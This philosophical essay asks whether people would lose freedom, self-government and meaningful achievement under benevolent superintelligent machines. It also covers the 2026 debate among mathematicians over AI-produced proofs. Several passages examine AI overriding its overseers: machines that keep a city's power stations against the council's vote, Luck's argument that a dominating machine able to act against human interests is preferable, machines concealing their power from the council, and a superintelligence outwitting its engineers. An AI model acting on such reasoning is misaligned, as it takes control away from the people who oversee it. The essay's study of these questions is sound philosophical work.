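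Luck then checks whether any of Sparrow's reasons apply to the machine but not to God, and finds that they all apply to both. God's goodness makes no difference, since Sparrow denies that a benevolent dictator leaves people free. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove him if they disliked the result, and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow also doubts whether a machine with fixed desires is an agent, but a perfectly good God cannot want to do anything immoral, and believers still think of him as an agent. Luck adds that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too.

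Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, whether or not they believe in one. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like God to exist, but a committed republican could agree that nobody is free in a universe with an all-powerful ruler, and be glad if there isn't one. Luck also points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a republic, which suggests that Pettit might welcome such rulers. Luck admits that the remark may be only rhetorical. It also concerned creatures who could maintain a system of checks on power, not a ruler whom nobody can check.

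Those who want to keep both belief in God and Pettit's account of freedom must reject one of the argument's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be free. He describes two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, slides into extreme decadence despite the machine's efforts, and, afraid of losing its luxuries, decides to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the machine in it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want a machine that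 never acts against their interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all.

The example proves less than it seems to, even though few people would disagree about which future is better. The humans in the first future dominate the aliens they do not kill, so a republican who cares about everyone's freedom can prefer the second on republican grounds. The machine in the second future also acts to protect third parties. States do the same when they stop one citizen from attacking another, and republicans accept this as long as the citizens control the state. The council that wanted its power stations back was not planning to attack anyone. A machine that intervened only to prevent atrocities would have a far narrower role than the machines in kind custody, which overrule people about how to run their own city.

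Luck's other example is closer to that situation, because parents do overrule children about their own lives. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children. In her view, society could prevent this only by giving up things that matter more, such as adequate care and intimacy, so parents should aim for the least dominating way of bringing up a child. Luck uses parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children and need a guardian. But parenthood has limits that kind custody lacks. The law restricts what parents may do, and their power shrinks as the child grows up. Few people would defend a parent who still made all the decisions for a forty-year-old.

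Luck proposes a weaker premise in its place, that people should want freedom, but not so much that nobody could ever rightly dominate them. He calls this optimal freedom, in contrast to maximal freedom. An optimal dominator would give people as much freedom as possible, count any loss of freedom as a harm, and interfere only when that was right. It would let a parent scold a child a little too harshly, but it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. Luck asks whether anyone should wish that there were no alien civilisation powerful enough to control humanity but good enough to interfere only when it was right. He finds such a wish suspiciously self-centred.

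These arguments do not undermine Sparrow's step 5. Luck agrees that people would be less free under a friendly superintelligence, and says he hopes he would not begrudge the machine's existence "despite the loss of freedom that might result". He refutes the assumption that this loss settles the matter. Sparrow partly concedes the point, since he allows that people might sometimes have reason to agree to become AI's pets, though he wants them to see the prospect as a threat and not a promise. The two philosophers therefore disagree about how heavily to weigh a loss that both recognise. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator, and people living under one could not correct it if it were not.

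### Is domination the same as unfreedom?

Luck accepts Pettit's theory and asks how much freedom matters. Other critics deny that domination, as Pettit defines it, takes away freedom. If they are right, this undermines step 5.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who lives near a community of ordinary people. He could overpower all of them, but he keeps to himself, foraging and meditating, and they live exactly as they would if he weren't there. According to Simpson, Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them any less free.

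Kramer and Ian Carter think they can explain the ordinary slave's condition without Pettit's theory. They measure freedom by the range of actions that a person can perform in combination without anyone preventing them. Moen illustrates this with Kramer's story of Barry, a bully who will not let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest grovels to him. Ernest is free to grovel and then eat the apple, but not to eat it without grovelling. Barry has removed some of Ernest's combinations of actions and so reduced his overall freedom. Most slaves of kind masters are in Ernest's position because they have to stay in their masters' favour, whereas the giant's neighbours do not have to do anything for the giant.

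A machine whose benevolence cannot fail closely resembles the giant, but the giant leaves people alone, whereas the machines in kind custody kept the power stations when the council voted to take them back. That is interference by any definition, so on Kramer and Carter's view the council is unfree to run its own power supply. They disagree with Pettit about everything else in the city. Kramer and Carter consider residents free to paint, marry, worship and argue as they like, since the machines will never stop them, while Pettit holds that residents do all of this by permission.

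Republicans reply that a reliably kind master is still a master. Lovett and Pettit say that a benevolent agent with an unhindered ability to interfere dominates people, however unlikely it is to use that ability. This restates the point in dispute, so it will not change the mind of somebody who feels no loss of freedom beside the giant's cave. Simpson fears that the debate could end in a standoff over words. "She will not interfere, but she could" describes the same facts as "She could interfere, but she will not", though the first sounds like a complaint and the second like reassurance.

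Thomas Simpson's own objection is that if Pettit is right, nobody has ever been free. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. The slave still has reason to stay on their good side, as he would with one kind master, so Pettit ought to say that they dominate him. But everyone is in a similar position. Simpson describes a young Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off any single attacker, but not a crowd. Suppose all the villagers have sincerely given up their belief in caste, and he now draws water without thinking of danger. Only their consciences stop the villagers from attacking him, and Pettit does not count a master's conscience as protection.

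The state cannot solve the problem, because it could dominate people too, and republicans rely on the citizens to keep it in check. But citizens who can together resist a government can also crush any one person. Even kings and generals are at the mercy of a large enough group. Simpson concludes that people can be free while depending on other people's good character, and that earlier republicans were right to care so much about civic virtue.

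This conclusion would help a defender of kind machines. If the villagers' decency is enough to make the young man free, perhaps a machine's decency could make a city free.

Lovett and Pettit answer that people who could in principle gang up on someone do not yet have power over that person. They imagine a woman who jogs each evening through a park near many people's homes, where any two residents could overpower her. Even two who wanted to would not yet have power over her, because they cannot act together until each knows that the other is willing and both know of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a decent society, it is risky to go around asking. In a racist town, by contrast, white customers in a café may all know that if one of them orders a black visitor to leave, the rest will back him up, so they dominate the visitor even if nobody says a word. Citizens can be ready in the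 same way to resist a government that abuses the constitution without being ready to turn on a random neighbour, since the habits and organisations that prepare them to defend the law make it hard to recruit them for a lynching.

The answer works for the jogger and the café, but less well for the slave with three masters, because the masters could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might have good reason to fear them, but say that he fears the likelihood of their forming a power they do not yet have. Moen adds that protective social norms can change, so people still depend on one another's wills even in a healthy republic.

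Neither side of this exchange gives much support to kind custody. If Lovett and Pettit are right, scattered strangers do not dominate anyone, but a single superintelligence already has the power to dominate without coordinating with others. If Simpson is right, some reliance on other people's goodness is unavoidable and compatible with freedom. But the young man at the well relies on many people of roughly equal strength, and if a few of them turned on him, others could defend him. The residents of the city rely on the machines for everything and have nobody else to turn to. A defender of the machines would have to show that total reliance is as harmless as partial reliance.

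Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit answers at length, thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery. In his view, its victims object to being somebody's inferior, a resentment he suggests goes back to the pecking orders of social animals. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains that, on this view, one person is subordinate to another when the other has power over them, has more power than they do over third parties, or has higher status for no good reason. The inequality also has to register with the people involved, through the use of the power, the superior's approval of it or the inferior's submission. It is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

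One of Kolodny's two complaints about the republican alternative is that republicans worry about what might have happened in some other possible world, when people should care about how others treat them in this one. Pettit replies that he is concerned with a fact about this world, namely that somebody has power. He distinguishes an existing agent's power to interfere from the possibility that such an agent will appear. A man whose neighbour holds a key to his house is already in that neighbour's power, while a man whose neighbour might one day steal a key needs to worry only in proportion to the likelihood of the theft.

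Kolodny's other complaint resembles Simpson's. He argues that if groups can dominate, as republicans believe, then domination is everywhere, because any collection of people might unite against someone. Pettit again replies that an alliance that might form is not yet an agent with power. He also thinks Kolodny is wrong about what words like "mastery" and "servitude" mean. In Pettit's view, slaves complain mainly of being vulnerable to a master's power, and their low rank follows from that vulnerability. But he concedes that domination and subordination may be two separate wrongs, both present in slavery.

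If Kolodny's complaint about inferiority and Pettit's about domination are separate, machine rule could be open to one and not the other. Kolodny holds that only individual, natural persons can subordinate anyone, because it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. An AI that ran a city like an impersonal civil service might then subordinate nobody, and the residents could live under it as one another's equals. An AI with a face, a name and opinions about the residents would be harder to classify, since Kolodny's reason for excluding states does not obviously apply to it. If the machines hid their power and let the council believe that it was in charge, no one would feel inferior to them, and Kolodny's complaint would no longer apply. Pettit's still would, because people can be dominated without knowing it. Many people would think the deceived council worse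 off than one that knows the machines are in charge, so Pettit's theory fits common opinion better on this point.

### Which futures the argument reaches

Kind custody meets all of Pettit's conditions. The machines can interfere, nobody else controls how they use that power, and it extends to every choice the residents make. This would still be true if the machines had returned the power stations when the council asked, because the council would have depended on their willingness, as the slave depends on his master's for an afternoon off. Guaranteed benevolence changes this conclusion only for those who side with Kramer or Simpson, and even they have to admit that the machines interfered by refusing to return the stations.

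In revocable delegation, the machines stand to the city roughly as Bob stands to Andrea. They interfere with people every day, by setting tariffs or closing roads, but on terms that the residents can change. The machines are hostages because the engineers keep up their own training. The machines may still slip out of control one day, which in Pettit's terms is a possibility *that* a dominating power will arise. The city should worry about this in proportion to how likely it is, but its people are free in the meantime. Sparrow would add that revocable delegation may not be possible with machines as capable as the ones he has in mind. If a superintelligence could outwit the engineers, their training would not give the residents control, and the residents would be in kind custody without having noticed.

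If the machines stopped being masters, someone else could take their place. If only a few engineers could switch the machines off, they would have power over everyone who depended on the machines. Republican thinkers have long asked who guards the guardians, and their traditional answer, which Pettit shares, is to divide power among many people. The residents are free only if they control the council and the council controls the engineers.

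Domination is a relation between an agent with power and someone whose choices it could interfere with. In peaceful replacement, no such person exists once the last resident has died, so the theory gives no reason to regret the empty city. It applies only to the centuries before. If the machines held final power while the population dwindled, the people were dominated, and would have been even if their numbers had been growing. If the people kept control until the end and simply had fewer children, they were free throughout, and a republican has no complaint.

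## Self-government, effort and achievement

People who can dismiss their machines are free in Pettit's sense, even if they never do anything harder than choose a restaurant. Some critics of machine rule think these people would still be missing something important. They think people need to make decisions and do difficult things themselves, and that good results provided by somebody else can't replace this.

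### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill attacks the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He grants the despot nearly everything: good laws, fair courts, well-judged taxes, and the best people in every position of trust. He does this even though good despots are rare, and he points out how much he is conceding. The monarch would have to be "all-seeing", with detailed knowledge of every branch of government in every district, and would have only twenty-four hours a day for the work. The machines in kind custody could do this work, though no king could.

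Mill then asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He expects them to be passive. Hardly anyone thinks about a question when their thoughts will have no effect, so people with no say in public affairs will stop thinking about them. Some intelligence will survive in households, among a few scholars and in the bureaucracy. Everyone else will know politics only the way people who have never handled a tool know carpentry. Their sympathies will shrink too, because "the food of feeling is action", and people who have nothing to do for their country will not care about it. They will turn to material comfort and then to amusement. Mill concludes that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. He blames the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans too spiritless to rebel against Tiberius.

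Parts of Mill's argument do not apply to machines whose benevolence cannot fail. No tyrant like Tiberius would succeed them, and they would keep out the invaders Mill expects to eventually overrun a passive nation. His historical evidence is also thin, consisting largely of Greece, Rome and a Victorian stereotype of "Oriental" peoples as stagnant. The remaining claim is the psychological one that people do not develop abilities they have no use for.

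Two decades earlier, in *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville had imagined an even gentler ruler, a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It keeps people safe, foresees their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns, until all it has left to do is spare them the trouble of thinking. He compares it to a parent, but one that keeps people in "perpetual childhood" instead of preparing them for adulthood.

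Mill worried most about people losing their say in great matters. Tocqueville was inclined to think that freedom matters more in small ones, because they come up every day and constant interference wears people down until they stop exercising their will. He much preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable one, but did not think elections would solve the problem. He thought people would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, and would choose badly because they had lost the habit of running their own lives.

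Tocqueville's objection therefore applies to some versions of revocable delegation, even though the argument from domination does not. If machines planned every resident's meals, friendships and career, the city's engineers could keep up their training and the council could still dismiss the machines, but most residents would remain in the perpetual childhood Tocqueville described.

### Better people, a better world, or an insult

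Mill and Tocqueville conflate three arguments. The first is that people become more capable and more public-spirited by governing themselves. The second is that self-government is valuable for its own sake. The third is that being managed is insulting, however well it is done.

If self-government matters only because it improves people, a kind machine could try to improve them in other ways, such as by running excellent schools, debating societies and expeditions. Mill anticipated this. He allows that a despot may educate the people, but says that any real education eventually makes them demand control of their own actions. A machine that succeeded in raising capable citizens would then have to hand over power or frustrate them. This is a good answer to a ruler who wants capable subjects, but a ruler satisfied with contented ones could avoid the problem by not educating them.

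Nobody knows what kind of people a machine-run world would produce. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Keiper and Schulman (2011) describe two pictures from science fiction. In one, people freed from work become artists, gardeners and thinkers. In the other, they become idle consumers without even the energy for proper hedonism. Keiper and Schulman think both pictures distort human nature, which combines base wants with high aspirations. Mill's prediction may hold for only some people, since plenty already learn dead languages or build model railways without expecting anything to come of it.

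Someone who thinks self-government has final value can ignore these predictions. Imagine two towns whose residents are equally capable, happy and well governed. Machines make the decisions in the first town, where evening classes keep everybody's mind sharp, and the residents make them in the second. Anyone who thinks the second town is better, even though its residents are no better off in any other way, thinks self-government has final value.

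A sceptic might reply that hardly anyone in a large democracy governs anything. A resident of a city of ten million has one vote, and if she loses, she lives under other people's choices. But people can value what they do as part of a group. A violinist in an orchestra of ninety helps to perform a symphony, which she would not do by staying at home and listening to a better recording. It is harder to say how much self-government is worth when it leads to harm. The engineers who took back the power stations caused blackouts that winter, and if a frail resident had died in the cold, his family might reasonably have asked whether the council's independence justified the risk.

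The complaint about insult comes closest to Tocqueville's remark that the new despotism "would degrade men without tormenting them". The philosopher Jonathan Quong explains the insult of paternalism in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). A paternalist tries to help someone because he doubts that she can manage the matter herself, and so treats her as less than an equal. The machines that kept the power stations doubted the council in this way. But the complaint faces a difficulty, because the blackouts in the other version of the story show that the machines were right.

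Overruling people can insult them even when the decision is right. In many countries, a doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the doctor knows that the refusal is a mistake. Most patients would be outraged if a surgeon ignored their refusal, and learning that the operation had been a good idea would not help much. The surgeon insults the patient by treating her decision as advice on a matter that was hers to settle. If that explanation is right, machines would insult people by overruling them about their own affairs, but not by doing work more competently than they could or by running the power stations at the council's request. It is also unclear whether a machine with no attitudes towards anyone can insult people at all.

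### Achievement and the result machine

People could accept all this, leave government to the machines, and still want to do something difficult with their lives. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives the most developed philosophical account of what that involves. In her view, an achievement is a process that leads to a product and meets two conditions. The process must be difficult, meaning that it takes a great deal of effort, and the person must competently cause the product, meaning that she understands well enough how her actions are bringing it about. A chemist who discovers a drug by accidentally knocking over a bottle has just been lucky, and a clerk who copies out a proof he cannot follow has not achieved what the mathematician did.

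Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise capacities central to being human. Effort exercises the will, and competent causation exercises reason. The product can be worthless. A climber who reaches a summit has produced nothing anyone needs, but she may have achieved a great deal.

This account leaves room for human achievement among superior machines. Difficulty depends on how much effort the person makes, even if a machine could do the same thing in a second. People still admire climbers who reach summits where a helicopter could land. Machines would threaten achievement only if they finished every task before people could start, or helped so much that the result no longer came from the person's own effort. Peaceful replacement would end human achievement, and it is not obvious that the machines would achieve anything in people's place. If the machine in the empty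 city wrote a symphony without effort, the symphony would not be an achievement in Bradford's sense, however beautiful it was.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined an "experience machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains while it seemed to them that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people had good reason not to plug in, partly because they want to do things, such as write a novel, and not just feel as if they were doing them.

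People ruled by kind machines would still live in the real world, unlike people in Nozick's experience machine. Their situation would be closer to using the result machine he mentions in the same passage, which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. The user gets a finished novel or a cured disease without having done the work. Nozick is disturbed most by the way such machines live people's lives for them. A machine ruler that cured every disease before any doctor could would act as a result machine for all of humanity.

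These thought experiments rely on readers' reactions, which may have other causes. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been in an experience machine all along, and reported in 2010 that around half chose to stay there in one version. If people prefer the life they are used to, that may also explain some of their unease about a future in which machines do everything.

### The problem with Aslan

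The best-known fictional example of life under kind machines is the Culture, a civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy and good-looking, live for about four hundred years and do not need money. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the large ships and habitats where these people live. In *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless", so it does good works among less advanced civilisations.

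Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on making superintelligence friendly, thinks this solution fails. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) complains that people in the Culture play complicated games whose results have no lasting consequences for their lives. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves. They also never seem to get any smarter.

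Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds have replaced the Culture's humans as the main characters, though he does not accuse the Minds of meddling or cruelty. He compares this to the Narnia books, where four children fight the White Witch but Aslan, a talking lion, musters the armies and defeats her. The children merely accompany him, and the plot would make more sense without him. Yudkowsky asks whether people who could have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds would prefer that, and he expects that many would. To the objection that nobody could have the wealth without the Minds, he answers that this makes them a necessary evil.

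Most people have never been the main character or had much influence on history, and a nurse does not usually feel robbed of her destiny because physicists understand the universe better than she does. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He thinks the universe probably contains minds far greater than any human one, and is not troubled by them as long as they are elsewhere. He objects to having to compete with them directly. But a nurse's patients still need her, whereas the Minds do not need anybody, so his complaint is stronger if it is about being unnecessary than if it is about being outranked.

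Yudkowsky does not object to superhuman minds as such. He would like existing people to grow gradually into Minds themselves, at a pace that is good for them, and then decide what kind of galaxy to create. He also suggests designing any new human-level minds so that they would not be bothered by being overshadowed. A commenter on his essay objected that, out of six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else just as a Mind does. The commenter called it "an odd moral stance" to hold that person back because others were not ready.

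### Games and other remaining purposes

One reply to Yudkowsky is that games are enough. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because without that rule she wouldn't be playing golf. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagines a utopia where computers instantly satisfy every wish and no scientific question remains unanswered. He argues that people there would have nothing to do but play games. Someone who built a house by hand, when he could have one by wishing for it, would be playing a game of carpentry.

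John Danaher, a philosopher in Ireland, develops this idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts that automation will weaken the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. He doubts that people should try to keep up with the machines, and recommends that they turn to games and virtual worlds, where they can still develop real skill, friendship and good character. Bradford's account supports him, because a difficult game can meet both of her conditions.

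Suits was less confident than this suggests. At the end of his book, the people of his utopia cannot bear to think that they are only playing games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than computer-made ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the computers, and after a while everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary work. Suits evidently suspected that many people need to believe that their efforts matter outside the game. In his story they get that belief only by deceiving themselves and banning the computers, which is not a comfortable solution for a defender of machine rule.

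Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines which purposes would survive in what he calls a solved world, where technology can do almost anything. He argues that losing paid work would be the smaller part of the change, because many leisure activities would become pointless too. People would have no practical reason to exercise if a pill made them just as fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge into their heads. They could still enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty and set themselves artificial goals, as game players do.

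Some purposes that are not artificial might also remain, because they require a particular person to act. If a dying man asks his daughter to sing at his funeral, a machine with a better voice cannot fulfil his wish. Keeping promises, honouring ancestors and continuing a tradition may also depend on who does them. Bostrom accepts that such reasons are less pressing than hunger or war, but thinks people might notice them more once the pressing ones had gone.

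Self-government may belong on this list. A machine can make a better decision than the council, but then the council has not made the decision. Residents who want to live by rules they made themselves therefore have a task that no machine can do for them. Unlike the daughter's song, this task is one that machines with final power can prevent people from doing.

### Tasks left open on purpose

A kind ruler that understood all this might hold back. Mill considers a despot who allows a free press, lets people manage local affairs, and consults an elected council while keeping the supreme power for himself. He thinks this would remove many of the evils of despotism, but that public opinion would sooner or later oppose the ruler. The ruler would then have to give way, and so become a constitutional king, or enter a conflict he must eventually lose. The port city has reached the same point, except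 that its machines cannot lose such a conflict. Its residents also have their freedom only by the machines' permission, which Mill, like Pettit, regards as a kind of slavery.

Mill accepted some absolute rulers, provided they used their power to prepare people to govern themselves. According to Chiu and Taylor's *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, he expected an enlightened despot to cultivate the habits that democracy requires, such as industriousness. A machine that followed this advice would behave like Tocqueville's good parent, and its kind custody would become a delegation that people could revoke. A harder case is a ruler that never intends to give up power but leaves some tasks to people so that they have something to do.

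Yudkowsky dismisses "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". *the culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay posted online, similarly calls the missions of the Culture's secret agents a sham, because the Minds could build artificial agents who would do the job better. But a job is not a sham just because someone else could do it better. A father may let his ten-year-old cook dinner even though he is the better cook. If she burns it, the family eats burnt food or makes toast. She really has cooked dinner, because the family has to live with the result. It would be a pretence if he had a second dinner ready and quietly swapped the plates.

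By this test, a kind ruler can leave people real tasks only if it accepts worse results, and its kindness limits how much worse they can be. For example, machines might leave a fatal disease uncured so that human doctors can have the satisfaction of curing it. If the machines let patients die in the meantime, they are not treating those patients well. If they step in before anybody dies, no patient's life depends on the doctors' work. The machines could hide their plan to step in, but then the doctors would be wrong about what depends on them, like the people in Nozick's tank. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recommends something similar, with simulated worlds where people believe they are saving everyone.

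The machines could still leave a great deal to people. They could let them design an ugly bridge, run slow trains, bring up their own children and put on bad plays. They could even let a city run its own power stations, if they kept the hospitals supplied during blackouts. Most of the harm would fall on the people who made the mistakes, and a ruler that cared about them might think a life with real tasks in it was worth that harm. But it would have to leave the results alone even when it knew better, and in kind custody only its own judgement makes it do so.

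### Mathematics when machines can prove theorems

Mathematicians have begun to face a version of this problem. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but they objected to how AI companies were using these problems as a benchmark.

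They argue that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems to develop their skills. A machine can now produce the answer without any of this happening. Tao (2026) repeated the point in October in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a talk, saying that problem-solving was a good proxy while proofs were scarce but has become misleading now that they are abundant.

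If the goal of mathematics is understanding, machines threaten it less than they seem to. A machine can prove a theorem for someone but cannot understand it for her, just as nobody can get fit for someone else. Leiden University (2026) reports that Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, has described the goal of research as human understanding specifically. People could still pursue that goal even if machines understood everything better than they do.

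Mill's psychological claim bears on whether enough people would pursue it. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow students who could follow the ideas but took much longer than the best in the class. Almost all of them gave up on research. Every mathematician, he writes, is about to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. Those students' decisions show that being able to understand something is not always enough to keep people at it. But the students had to compete for careers, so their decisions do not show that people stop thinking when someone else thinks faster.

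Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that mathematicians lie on a spectrum. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that they had the wrong temperament. An essay in Boston Review suggests that mathematicians talk about understanding because they want a respectable name for play.

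People who care most about solving problems lose more to machines, because a problem that a machine has solved is no longer open. After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, said the company had "annihilated" his field of research (Thompson 2026, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*). People can't recover the achievement by asking a machine for the proof themselves. Tao notes that users increasingly need no special expertise to obtain one. On Bradford's account, a person who types a short request and cannot follow the answer has neither made the effort nor competently caused the result.

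Other mathematicians are less troubled. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they had not fully digested. He adds that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it. That comparison works for people who only wanted to know their ship's position, but it overlooks anyone who valued the skill itself. In the same publication, Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the point, but observes that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at what universities rewarded.

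Chess is the usual example of a pursuit that people have kept up after machines surpassed them. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. People still play in enormous numbers, and they treat help from a computer as cheating. But Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go who lost to a machine in 2016, retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

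Chess also had the advantage of always having been a game. Two machines that play each other do not use up a game that two people might have played, whereas a machine that proves a conjecture settles the question for everyone. Mathematicians could respond by making their subject more like chess, with prizes for unaided proofs. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks they are entitled to change what they reward, because a theorem matters only as much as people decide it does. He calls humans "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased". He also gives a practical reason to keep training mathematicians: a society in which everyone defers to machines cannot govern them. The city's engineers kept up their training for the same reason. By this reasoning, some mathematical work would remain necessary in revocable delegation even if machines did it better.

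The companies could instead keep proofs of famous conjectures secret so that people could look for their own. This would preserve the kind of learning Gowers had as a child. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with a special case that Euler had settled more than two centuries earlier. He did not know about Euler, so he learned as much from the problem as he would have from an open one. He did not find a proof, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later.

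It might not be enough for a professional who knew about the secret. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Thompson that he had cried over the recent changes, and explained why by quoting a letter from Archimedes. In it, Archimedes expected "no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems, and Strogatz feels the letter is addressed to people like him. Unlike Archimedes, who left problems he could not solve, the companies would be leaving problems their machines had already solved.

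## The value of what humanity has already made

Archimedes' theorems have lasted for more than two thousand years because people kept copying them, teaching them and adding to them. People have looked after languages, courts, songs and cheesemaking methods in the same way. Some philosophers think this inheritance gives people a reason to keep human civilisation going, and that the reason would remain even if machines offered something better.

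The argument has three premises. First, the sciences, arts and institutions that people have built up, along with moral gains such as the abolition of slavery, are valuable for their own sake. Second, much of this lasts only while someone maintains it. Third, a substitute, even a better one, would be a different thing with a different history. If these premises are true, replacing human civilisation would destroy something valuable. The gain from the replacement might be large enough to justify that loss, but it would not undo it.

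### Cohen's defence of existing things

Late in life, the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen also defended what he called conservatism, though not the politics of conservative parties. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes it as a bias towards keeping what has value, "even in the face of replacing it by something of greater value". Cohen opposed the view that things matter only for the value they contain, which implies that we should destroy a thing whenever doing so lets us make something more valuable.

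Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, use Michelangelo's David to illustrate the disagreement. They imagine that he carved it from a unique piece of material, then realised he could destroy the statue and use the material for an even more beautiful Eve. Everyone agrees Eve would be better, and there is no risk of failure. Someone who cares only about the total amount of beauty should let him go ahead. Cohen would keep David, because he thinks valuing a statue means valuing that particular object as well as its beauty. He calls this extra value "particular value".

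Personal value depends on a relationship. A bride may keep her wedding dress for decades although it isn't especially beautiful, and she would not swap it for a finer one. A stranger has no such reason to keep it. Pugh and colleagues also describe a family with an arthritic old dog. A friend offers them a livelier, friendlier puppy, but if they had the old dog put down to take it, they would not have valued her properly. If she were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to end her life, but on Cohen's view the family should still be sorry to lose her.

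Cohen applied both ideas to humanity. He thought people have a reason to preserve human beings because humans have a certain kind of value, and another because "they are us". This second reason is a form of partiality, and can be criticized as prejudice. He also thought that people should accept some things as given. He imagined a man gradually replacing his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and found it "ghastly". He did not want to remove all of humanity's faults, such as envy, partly because they belong to the whole that people cherish.

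Cohen does not need to prize humans for their natural origin, which Shiller thought ad hoc. As Pugh and colleagues point out, his argument does not require human nature to be better than any other nature that evolution might have produced. If people had turned out very different, that other nature would have had particular value instead, simply because it existed.

Cohen's bias counts against peaceful replacement only if humanity or its civilisation is an existing thing in its own right, because each resident of the dying city lives out a full life and future humans do not exist yet. Cohen did think this way about All Souls, his Oxford college. He did not want anyone to make it better at promoting research if this would destroy its identity. All Souls has outlived everyone who founded it in 1438, and civilisation might outlast its members in a similar way.

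Pugh and colleagues suspect that much of the force of Cohen's examples comes from the objects' history. They imagine that Michelangelo carves Eve without touching David, then immediately thinks of an even better statue that he could make only by destroying Eve. Few people would object to this as strongly as to the loss of David, which has been admired for centuries. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly suggests that counting historical significance as a source of final value can explain many such cases. Humanity has built up that significance over thousands of years, and a new machine civilisation would start with none.

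### How much better a replacement must be

Cohen's bias is not absolute. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which the essay was reprinted, sets out the rule it implies. People should replace an existing thing *x* with a new thing *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where *x* and *y* stand for how valuable the two things are in themselves, and Δ(*x*) is the particular value of the existing one.

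Suppose an old theatre is worth 100 and has a further particular value of 20. An architect offers to demolish it and build one worth 105. The town should refuse, because it would gain 5 and lose 20. If the new theatre would be worth 1,000, the town should accept, because it would gain 900 and lose 20. The reason to keep the old theatre is outweighed once the replacement is worth more than 120.

| Particular value of the old theatre | Replacement worth 105 | Replacement worth 1,000 |
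|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replace | Replace |
| 20 | Keep | Replace |
| 950 | Keep | Keep |

Cohen never said how large the bias should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an earlier version of the essay in which Cohen tells readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacement, so the bias is not a veto. He also held that justice always overrides it.

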